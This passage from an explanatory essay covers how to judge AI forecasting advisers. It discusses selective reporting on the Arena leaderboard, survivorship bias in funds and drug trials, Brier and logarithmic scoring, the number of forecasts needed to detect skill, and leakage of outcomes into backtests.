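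The best-documented dispute over hidden trials in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing several unreleased models there under anonymous labels and publishing only the score they preferred. By their count, Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27 private models between January and March 2025, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

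Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model to Arena twice to measure how much a second attempt could help. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made the tested models and competes on the leaderboard.

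Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. In this case, the higher score was 17 points above the lower one.

The size of the gain is less clear. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that they depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores were spread. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. The margins of error in the Cohere test were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the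 usual 95% margins. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points. Luck alone therefore seems to add 10 or 20 points rather than 100, which is still enough to pass several competitors.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, also makes the fair point that the simulation mixed together two effects of selection. The first is that selection helps a company find its best variant, which is part of a benchmark's job. The second is that the winning score is partly luck. Only the luck is misleading, and it fades as people who had no part in the selection cast new votes.

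Arena changed its rules along these lines. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* includes the same threshold. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the threshold, so any model that people voted on before its release now has a preliminary score until it has enough votes from after the release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting, and once it starts testing a public model, it will not stop until it has published a score.

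Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena still lets developers test several unreleased models, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. The public gets a fairer score for the model the developer releases, but doesn't learn how many others the developer withdrew.

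The purchasing manager can use Arena's solution and count only the forecasts the adviser makes after the vendor has chosen it. At 50 deliveries a week, she would have 350 new forecasts in seven weeks. Someone buying forecasts of five-year economic growth would have to wait five years to check new ones, so they need to know about the private trials.

### Closed funds and unpublished drug trials

Investors have long had trouble with abandoned products because fund companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into others. Averaging only the funds that exist today therefore overstates returns. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured the error by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. If a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its investors' returns. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*,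 reports that Elton, Gruber and Blake found an overstatement of between zero and two percentage points a year, and that two other studies found 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Even one percentage point a year matters to an investor choosing among funds whose results differ by little more than that. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund manager Dimensional, examines US share funds from 1991 to 2020. The median fund's alpha (its return compared with a benchmark) was −0.84% a year among surviving funds and −1.44% when closed funds were included.

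The bias also grows with the length of the record, since bad funds have had more time to disappear. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), a later article with the same title as Carhart's, found that the bias was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples but 1% in samples longer than 15 years. It also found that looking only at survivors weakens the evidence that good funds stay good. One likely reason is that a fund with several bad years remains in the sample only if it recovers, so the survivors' histories contain too many recoveries. A buyer who studied only the AI advisers still on sale could likewise wrongly conclude that past accuracy is a poor guide to future accuracy.

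*Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) traces such errors to people ignoring the shorter records of strategies that closed. The investment industry addresses this with a voluntary code, the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS). A firm that follows the code groups its portfolios by strategy into composites and reports results for each one. The firm must include every fee-paying portfolio it manages at its own discretion in at least one composite. When a portfolio closes, its results through the last full period the firm managed it stay in the composite's history.

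The equivalent for an AI vendor would be to report one record for all the delivery advisers it has ever sold, including the two it withdrew. But GIPS doesn't require a firm to include portfolios that pay no fees. A firm can therefore try several strategies with its own money and offer customers only the one that did well, much as a developer can with private trials.

Medical researchers have been able to measure selective reporting more directly, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its later-stage trials, whether or not it publishes them. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals, and *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises their findings. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared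 in print. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, and 11 of the 14 that did gave the impression of a positive result. In the journals, 94% of the trials seemed to have succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Since 2005, researchers have had to register clinical trials in advance, and a 2007 US law requires them to report the results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's conclusion, up from 11%. Their exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale where the newer drugs' true effect was 0.24.

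Registration probably helped, but the comparison can't prove it. The newer group had only 15 negative trials, and its trials were also about three times as large as the older ones. Selective publication also continued. Both positive trials of one drug, vilazodone, appeared in journals, but none of the five negative ones did.

A published trial can still be misreported. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including 74 from an earlier study. Ten trials that the FDA judged negative were published as positive because the reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. The same could happen to a forecast log if a vendor registered its questions but not the rules for resolving them.

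### Testing the defences

The best protection against dropped forecasts is for someone other than the vendor to set the questions. If the hospitals send the adviser the same 50 supplier questions every Monday, there should be 2,600 forecasts at the end of the year. If the vendor deleted some incorrect forecasts, the manager could tell by counting the rest. In Foresight Arena, each commitment covers the round's whole list, so an agent can skip a round but not individual questions within it. However, a fixed list doesn't prevent the use of extra accounts, since 20 agents can all answer it.

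A fixed list also doesn't suit an adviser that answers whatever its users ask. The vendor can instead number each answer and give the customer a signed receipt with that number. If the log jumps from entry 1,411 to entry 1,413, anyone can see that an entry is missing, and the customer with receipt 1,412 can show what it was. The customer has to insist on a receipt every time, because otherwise the vendor could give doubtful advice without logging it. Numbering also can't reveal a second log with its own unbroken sequence.

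A contest should penalize withheld reveals heavily enough that an agent can't benefit from hiding bad forecasts. Suppose it scored each missing forecast as if the agent had copied the market price, for an edge of zero. The agent with no skill could then hide its losing rounds and still average about +0.023 over all 50. If each missing forecast instead gets the worst possible Brier score, which is 1, hiding one can never improve the agent's score. But this rule also penalizes honest agents heavily for mistakes. One with an average score of 0.20 that loses its salt in a single round out of 50 would end up at 0.216, and that difference of 0.016 is more than most agents could hope to gain over the market. A sensible agent would leave a copy of each forecast and salt with a third party that publishes them if the agent fails to.

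Organisers can also exclude participants who withhold information. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, used to survey only the winners about their methods. It then made the survey compulsory for all entrants and barred anyone who didn't reply from winning prizes in the next tournament. Metaculus reports that 29 of the 39 developers who responded about the autumn 2025 tournament had won prizes. The penalty gives developers little reason to reply if they don't expect to win future prizes.

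Another approach, time-lock encryption (also called timed-release encryption), takes the decision to reveal a forecast away from the vendor. The vendor publishes the forecast itself in encrypted form, and anyone can open it after a set date. In one design, a group of independent servers jointly publishes the key on that date. Users have to trust that the servers' operators won't conspire to open forecasts early and that enough of the servers will still be running then. The rules also have to count an unreadable forecast as a failure, or the vendor could encrypt nonsense to avoid making a prediction.

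George, who built the web app for sealed predictions, wrote that this kind of encryption wasn't mature enough to use yet. His app relies on a trusted operator instead. Users can't delete claims, because George wanted to stop people from making many similar claims and keeping only the ones that came true. He also considered letting users delete claims while leaving a public note of the date and subject.

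Forced disclosure also makes the 1,024 coin-flip accounts less convincing. If all the accounts open in the same public place, readers can see that there were 1,024 of them and that one perfect result was to be expected, even without knowing who owned them. Similarly, a reader of a contest with 200 agents can treat the leader as the best of 200 attempts. Under the earlier assumptions, luck would give that leader an edge of about +0.022, so only a clearly larger edge would be impressive. But this means an honest developer with one agent needs a larger edge to impress readers because strangers also entered.

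Private trials never reach the public log, so only a rule that vendors register variants can reveal them. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer settled on the set before seeing any results. They warn that a declared number doesn't by itself prove that the developer followed that procedure. Drug regulators can enforce a similar rule because a company can't sell a drug without their approval. No one has that power over AI forecasters, but a large buyer can gain some by refusing to count any forecast a version made before the vendor registered it. A vendor could still register 20 versions and later mention only one, so the register has to be public and keep the names of withdrawn versions.

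All rules about a developer's other agents depend on knowing who the developer is. Organizers can require proof of identity and allow one agent per company, so that a cheater would need a new company or a willing friend instead of just a free blockchain address. These requirements also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and they would make an open contest such as Foresight Arena much less open.

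The hospitals are in a better position than a contest organiser because they sign a contract with a named company. They can have the vendor state in it how many versions it tested on live deliveries, which other advisers it has sold and where those advisers' logs are. The vendor could lie, but an employee or a former customer might expose the lie, and the hospitals would then have a claim for breach of contract.

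## Scoring forecasts and counting how many are needed

Suppose the contract works, and after a year the hospitals hold 2,600 delivery forecasts, with none late or missing. The purchasing manager can now ask her third question, how good the forecasts were compared with a simple rule. To answer it, she needs a score that the adviser can't improve by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe, and enough forecasts to tell skill from luck.

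### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the adviser gives the glove supplier a 30% chance of missing its delivery and the supplier misses, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the supplier delivers, the score is 0.3² = 0.09. A record's score is the average over its forecasts, and lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

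Suppose the adviser believes that a miss has probability q but reports p. The score it should expect is

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
   = p² − 2pq + q
   = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The term q(1 − q) is the same whatever the adviser reports. The other term is a square, which is smallest when p = q, so the adviser can expect its best score only by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. It also follows that a forecast that is off by e scores e² worse on average, whatever the true probability, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. An error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

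The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The 30% forecast scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the supplier misses and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it delivers, and a score closer to zero is better. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If one adviser gave 1% to an event that happened and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. An adviser that gave the event 0% would score minus infinity, so the scorekeeper has to cap the penalty or forbid forecasts of 0% and 100%.

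### Percent correct and trading profit

The "92% accurate" in the vendor's brochure is not a proper score. A 49% risk for the saline supplier counts the same as a 1% risk, although the manager would act on them very differently. An adviser that is 51% sure also loses nothing by claiming to be 99% sure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes/no questions.

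Scoring forecasts by the plain gap instead of the squared gap rewards exaggeration. If the adviser believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected gap of 0.42, while saying 100% gives 0.30.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, wanted a score that was easier to interpret than the Brier score. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. They said it was strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Readers objected that for a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which does not meet that standard, and the institute withdrew the claim in March 2026. In the institute's example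 with ten independent questions, the best report was already very close to the honest one, so the error matters little for a long record. The index also isn't the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has a Brier Index of 51%.

Trading profit depends on more than the accuracy of a trader's forecasts. Two traders with identical forecasts can earn different profits because one staked more on the questions that went wrong, or sold before the price fell. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a contest in which six leading models lost 22.6% on average on one prediction market, Kalshi, but only 1.1% on another, Polymarket. Paleka and colleagues would still report profit for a system that already does well on the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because it helps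 to show whether the system's forecasts contain information that other forecasters lack.

### Calibration and resolving power

A single Brier score mixes two abilities that matter to the manager in different ways. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, and then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolving power.

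Uncertainty is the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between what the adviser said in each group and how often the event happened there. Resolving power is the average squared gap between each group's actual frequency and the base rate, so it is high when the adviser separates risky deliveries from safe ones. (Murphy called it "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for settling a question.)

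Suppose that over four weeks the adviser makes 200 forecasts using only two probabilities, and that 16 deliveries, or 8%, fail.

| Adviser said | Forecasts | Misses | Actual rate | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 4 | 2.5% | 0.000625 | 0.003025 |
| 40% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.0484 |
| Weighted average | 200 | 16 | 8% | 0.0025 | 0.0121 |

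Uncertainty is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the Brier score is 0.0736 + 0.0025 − 0.0121 = 0.0640. Averaging the 200 squared gaps directly gives the same result.

A rival adviser that gives every delivery an 8% risk of failure would be perfectly calibrated on this record, because 8% of the deliveries failed. But it would have no resolving power, and its Brier score would be 0.0736. The first adviser is worse calibrated but much more useful, because the rival gives the glove supplier and the most reliable supplier the same risk, so the manager can't use it to decide which orders to move.

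She can also correct the adviser's poor calibration herself by reading its 40% as 30%, but no adjustment to the rival's 8% would show her which supplier is in trouble. She shouldn't make the correction too quickly, because if the true risk in that group were 40%, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing 12 or fewer misses.

Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a papal election. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others is badly calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. Yet the second forecast is more informative and has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. A vendor that advertises only good calibration has therefore shown very little, and a forecaster can pass some calibration tests without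 knowing anything about the subject.

The split works best when all the forecasts concern the same kind of event, such as the hospitals' weekly deliveries. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that it doesn't carry over easily to records that mix topics and time spans. In a contest with questions on elections, football and the price of Bitcoin, an adviser can get credit for resolving power just by knowing that some kinds of event are rarer than others.

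### Baselines and edge

A Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. If an event has probability q, even a forecaster who knows q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. Hoessly simulated medical predictions with different spreads of risk. A perfect model had a median score of 0.168 with one spread, while a model that overestimated the risks by ten percentage points got a better (lower) score of 0.064 with another spread, where outcomes were easier to predict.

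The manager therefore needs a baseline, a simple forecast for the same questions. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is too easy to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older language models on Polymarket questions without access to news. On about 1,500 of the more recent questions, the weakest model scored 0.234, better than always saying 50% but worse than the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so their forecasts contained some information about the individual questions.

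No betting market covers glove deliveries, so a sensible baseline for the hospitals is each supplier's own miss rate over the previous year. This is harder to beat than a forecast of 8% for every supplier, because a few suppliers probably cause most of the missed deliveries and the manager already knows who they are.

Where a market exists, its price is the usual baseline. An adviser's edge is the baseline's Brier score minus the adviser's. Suppose the market price implies a probability of 0.60 for an event and the adviser forecasts 0.80.

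- If the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the adviser 0.04, an edge of +0.12.
- If it doesn't, the market scores 0.36 and the adviser 0.64, an edge of −0.28.

The adviser ties with the market on average if such events happen 70% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. If the adviser's 80% is right, its average edge is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04. This equals the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.2², as Hoessly's rule predicts, because the market's error of 0.2 adds 0.2² to its average penalty. If the market is right instead, the adviser's average edge is −0.04.

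An adviser's edge is the market's Brier score minus its own, so an adviser that copies the market price has an edge of exactly zero, meaning it did no better than the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that if every system answered the same questions, ranking them by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because each system's score is subtracted from the same market score. An adviser that copies the price can therefore come first on either measure if the other systems are weak.

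An adviser with a negative edge may still be worth consulting. If the true probability is 70%, the market price implies 60% and the adviser forecasts 85%, the adviser's expected edge is 0.01 − 0.0225 = −0.0125. But the average of the market's and the adviser's probabilities is 72.5%, which has an expected edge of about 0.009. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, therefore proposes measuring how much combining a forecast with the market price improves on the price alone.

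### Comparing systems that answered different questions

If two advisers have answered enough of the same questions, the manager should compare them only on those, question by question. Li and colleagues did this for successive versions of the same models and found that the newer of two Opus models scored 0.009 worse than the older one. This comparison also removes a lot of noise, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both forecasters' scores. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the standard error was 0.0099 for the leading agent's Brier score and 0.0036 for its advantage over the market on the same questions.

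Advisers that share no questions can be compared through a third system that answered both sets. Suppose adviser A scores 0.10 on its questions and adviser B scores 0.14 on others, where lower is better. System C scored 0.08 on A's questions and 0.15 on B's. A's questions were easier, and B ranks higher because it beat C by 0.01, while A lost to C by 0.02.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty on a large scale. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), it measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. For its other questions, generated from economic and other statistics, it uses a model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's own simulations, the adjusted ranking had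 a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

The chain of models linking two forecasters can be long. ForecastBench's superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered their questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shared no questions with them, so the two were compared only through intermediate models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls this "extrapolated, not head-to-head". Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is sound, and Bastani and colleagues list the same limitation.

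Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove every difference between question sets either. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best against the market when the price was close to 50%, so a system that happens to get many such questions will look better than it is. The effect was much weaker among the strongest forecasters.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts and their edge over the market hadn't changed. The institute calculates the index by adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, and that average had risen. A buyer comparing vendors' figures from different months should therefore ask for each vendor's edge over the market.

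### From one forecast to 350

With the market at 0.60 and the adviser at 0.80, a single question produces an edge of +0.12 or −0.28 and never the +0.04 that the adviser earns on average. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov worked out how many questions it takes for the average to emerge from this noise. The two possible edges always differ by twice the gap between the forecasts, in this case 0.40. A quantity that takes one of two values a distance d apart, with probabilities q and 1 − q, has a variance of q(1 − q)d². Writing b for the market's probability and p for the adviser's,

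variance of the edge on one question = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. For events with near-even odds, 4q(1 − q) is close to 1, so the standard error is roughly the gap divided by √n.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov then set two conditions. An adviser with no edge should pass the test by luck only 5% of the time, which puts the pass mark at 1.645 standard errors. An adviser with a true edge of a should pass 80% of the time, so its edge must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the mark. Together these make 2.487 standard errors, and solving for n gives

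n ≈ 2.487² × gap² ÷ a² ≈ 6.2 × gap² ÷ a².

They assume that the adviser always differs from the market by 0.15, which gives the second and third columns of this table.

| True edge | Forecasts needed, gap fixed at 0.15 | Rounds of seven questions | Forecasts needed, gap fitted to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 | about 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 | about 620 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 | about 310 |
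| 0.03 | 155 | 23 | about 210 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 | about 120 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 2 | about 60 |

If an adviser is calibrated and has already taken the market price into account, its edge equals the squared gap, so a fixed gap of 0.15 fits only an edge of 0.0225. For such advisers, the last column replaces gap² in the formula with the edge, a, giving n ≈ 6.2 ÷ a. Halving the edge then doubles the number of forecasts needed instead of quadrupling it.

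The top and bottom rows of the original calculation describe odd advisers. With a gap of 0.15, an adviser has an edge of only 0.005 if it overshoots, moving 15 points away from the market when the true probability is 9 points away. For an edge of 0.10, the market must be wrong by 41 points and the adviser must correct only 15 of them. Fourteen forecasts are enough only for an adviser that finds errors that large and corrects so little of them. The two calculations roughly agree near an edge of 0.02, so about 350 forecasts is a sensible figure to remember.

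Even with 350 forecasts, the standard error is 0.008, so an adviser with a true edge of 0.02 will usually have a measured edge between 0.004 and 0.036, and will fail the test one time in five. The figure of 350 applies to a single adviser that the buyer picked in advance, but a buyer who picks the best of 20 needs a longer record.

The hospitals' events are far from even odds, so the manager has to use the full formula. In the table of 200 deliveries, the adviser beat a constant forecast of 8% by 0.0096, but the standard error of that edge is 0.0093, so luck could easily explain it. If the true edge is that size, she needs about 1,160 forecasts to pass the same test, which would take 23 weeks to collect. If she cares only about surgical supplies, and they make up a tenth of the deliveries, it would take more than four years.

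Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper also contains a leaderboard that names well-known models. The leaderboard's numbers are simulated and the names only label types of forecaster, so it is no evidence that one model forecasts better than another. After about 350 forecasts, the best simulated agent had an edge of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, too small to distinguish from zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov revised the paper in May 2026 but still deferred live results to a future version.

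Real edges can be about as hard to measure precisely. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' median forecast beat the market by 0.0173 on 57 ForecastBench questions. The 95% interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the true edge could be almost nothing or about twice the measured one.

### Linked outcomes

All these counts assume the questions are independent, but deliveries aren't. A port strike can make 20 suppliers miss in the same week, and an adviser that predicted the strike gets 20 good scores for one insight. The usual correction divides the number of forecasts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of linked forecasts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their edges. With 50 forecasts a week and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The year's 2,600 forecasts then count as about 440 independent ones, and the 23 weeks become more than two and a half years.

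The manager can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the adviser's edge over each week and treating the 52 weekly averages as her data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest a similar grouping for rounds that contain several questions about one election. When a shortage lasts for months, the weeks can be linked too, and then she has to use longer blocks.

Links between questions on different subjects are harder to see. Paleka and colleagues point out that the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election affected many political and economic questions about 2025. A forecaster who happened to guess the election right could have done well on all of them.

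A duplicate forecast raises the count without adding information. WorldMonitor's October audit found that its scorer had counted some forecasts twice.

### Checking a record as it grows

A public record grows every week, and readers check it whenever they like. But a 5% significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if it is run once, at a time fixed in advance. Suppose the manager runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after every round on an adviser with no edge. The chance that the adviser will have looked significantly better or worse than the baseline at least once is about 19% after ten rounds and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising as long as she keeps testing. A vendor that chooses when to advertise its record benefits from the same effect.

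The simplest remedy is to set the date of the test in advance. ForecastBench, for example, adds a new model to its leaderboard only after 50 days of forecasts, because earlier estimates are unreliable.

Another remedy, which uses the logarithmic score, works however often anyone checks the results. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, on each question in turn, splits the whole pot between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the adviser's probabilities, betting at the market's odds. If the adviser's probability of "yes" is p = 0.80 and the market's is b = 0.60, the bettor puts 80% of the pot on "yes" and 20% on "no". The pot is multiplied by p/b = 4/3 if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) = 1/2 if it doesn't. If the market's probabilities are right, the average factor is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1, so the bets make nothing on average, and the chance that the pot ever reaches $20 is at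 most one in 20.

The logarithm of the pot is the adviser's total logarithmic score minus the market's, so anyone with the record can calculate the pot. When several questions settle together, splitting the pot equally among them preserves the guarantee even if their outcomes are linked. A pot of $20 is good evidence that the prices were wrong in ways the adviser had noticed, but the manager still needs the average edge to know how much more accurate the adviser is.

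### Rare events

Claims about rare events require the longest records to settle. Suppose a vendor reports 300 deliveries in a row without a serious failure. A failure rate of 1% would still produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so the record can't rule that rate out. In general, n cases without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. By the same rule, testing Pieces' claimed error rate would require 300,000 checks.

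It takes even longer to show that one forecaster judges rare risks better than another. Suppose the baseline gives every supplier a 1% chance of a serious failure each week, and the adviser correctly says 2%. By the full variance formula, the manager needs about 4,850 forecasts to confirm that the adviser is more accurate, which would take nearly two years at 50 a week. If the figures are 0.1% and 0.2%, she needs about 49,000, which would take 19 years.

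An average Brier score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions, for an average of 0.125. Another can only say 5% for each rare event but lowers its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher even if the rare events are the ones the user cares about.

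The manager can score the rare events separately and use the logarithmic score, which gives an adviser a severe penalty for calling an event very unlikely when it then happens. But the result then depends on how accurately outcomes are graded. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved. If graders get 1% of outcomes wrong, they will record an event with a true risk of 0.1% as happening about 1.1% of the time, and an adviser that says 1.1% will get a better score than one that says 0.1%.

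## Backtests, live tests and the results of AI forecasters so far

In a backtest, a system forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The hospitals' vendor could tell a new version of its adviser that today is Monday 6 January 2025, collect its 50 delivery forecasts, repeat this for every week of the year, and have all 2,600 forecasts scored by the next morning. This is useful to a vendor that releases a new version every few months and can't wait half a year to find out whether each one beats the last. In a live test, the system makes its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but it can take months or years.

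### How the future leaks into a backtest

A backtest measures foresight only if the system can't find out what happened next, and sometimes the choice of questions reveals this. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester who already has the answer in 2025 can only have it because she died before then. A system given the question in a 2025 backtest can therefore work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health.

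Paleka and colleagues looked for such giveaways in several research datasets. Halawi and colleagues selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with much later deadlines. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the war had already started. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early like this. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

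Even these small shares of leaky questions matter, because good forecasters differ only slightly in real accuracy. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and answers the leaky ones perfectly. A 3.8% share of leaky questions improves its average score by about 0.008, and a 10% share improves it by 0.02, which is more than the superforecasters' measured edge over the market on ForecastBench.

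Questions that a language model writes from old news articles give away more about their answers, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

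They also measured how often the answer could be guessed from a question's wording. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of the dataset and tested it on later questions without any search. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, and up to 80% of those with four options, where guessing would get 25%. The model had no information about the events, so it must have learned patterns in the questions. On yes/no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

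Backtests can also leave out questions that a forecaster would have faced at the time. Newspapers write less about a company once it has shut down, so questions drawn from the news will rarely cover its later revenue. If the hospitals' vendor built its backtest from the current list of suppliers, the backtest would leave out any that went bankrupt during the year and the deliveries they missed.

Backtesting an adviser that searches the web requires a search engine that hides everything published after the pretended date, and ordinary search engines do this badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Website owners often update a page without changing its date,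 and an old article may appear beside new comments or headlines.

Correctly dated pages can also leak information about later events, because search engines rank old pages using later data. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A forecaster who saw those results would have a hint that the institute would matter.

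Testers can filter out articles that mention later events, but this creates a different bias. If a newspaper reported on Tuesday that the glove shipment was on schedule and corrected the article on Friday, the filter removes the whole article. The system is then not given the misleading report that a forecaster would have read on Tuesday, so the test overstates its accuracy.

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data to warn users about stale answers, but the date doesn't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already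 discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer boundary, as long as the developer doesn't later change the model or its standing instructions.

Li and colleagues tested four Claude models, two of which may have read about some of the outcomes in their training data. They treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as beyond the training data of all four, but they list the cutoff of Opus 4.6 as August 2025 and that of Sonnet 4.6 as January 2026.

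Prior knowledge of the outcomes probably distorted the scores only slightly. All four Claude models could have read about questions that resolved before 2025, yet they scored worse on those (0.196 to 0.220) than on the later ones (0.183 to 0.192). The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions. Memory seems to help mainly with famous events. Heavily traded markets were harder for the Claude models than obscure ones on the newer questions, but not on the older ones.

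Paleka and colleagues argue that a reader of a backtest can't tell whether leaks inflated the results. They don't claim to have proved that this happened in any particular case.

### An archive frozen at the forecast date

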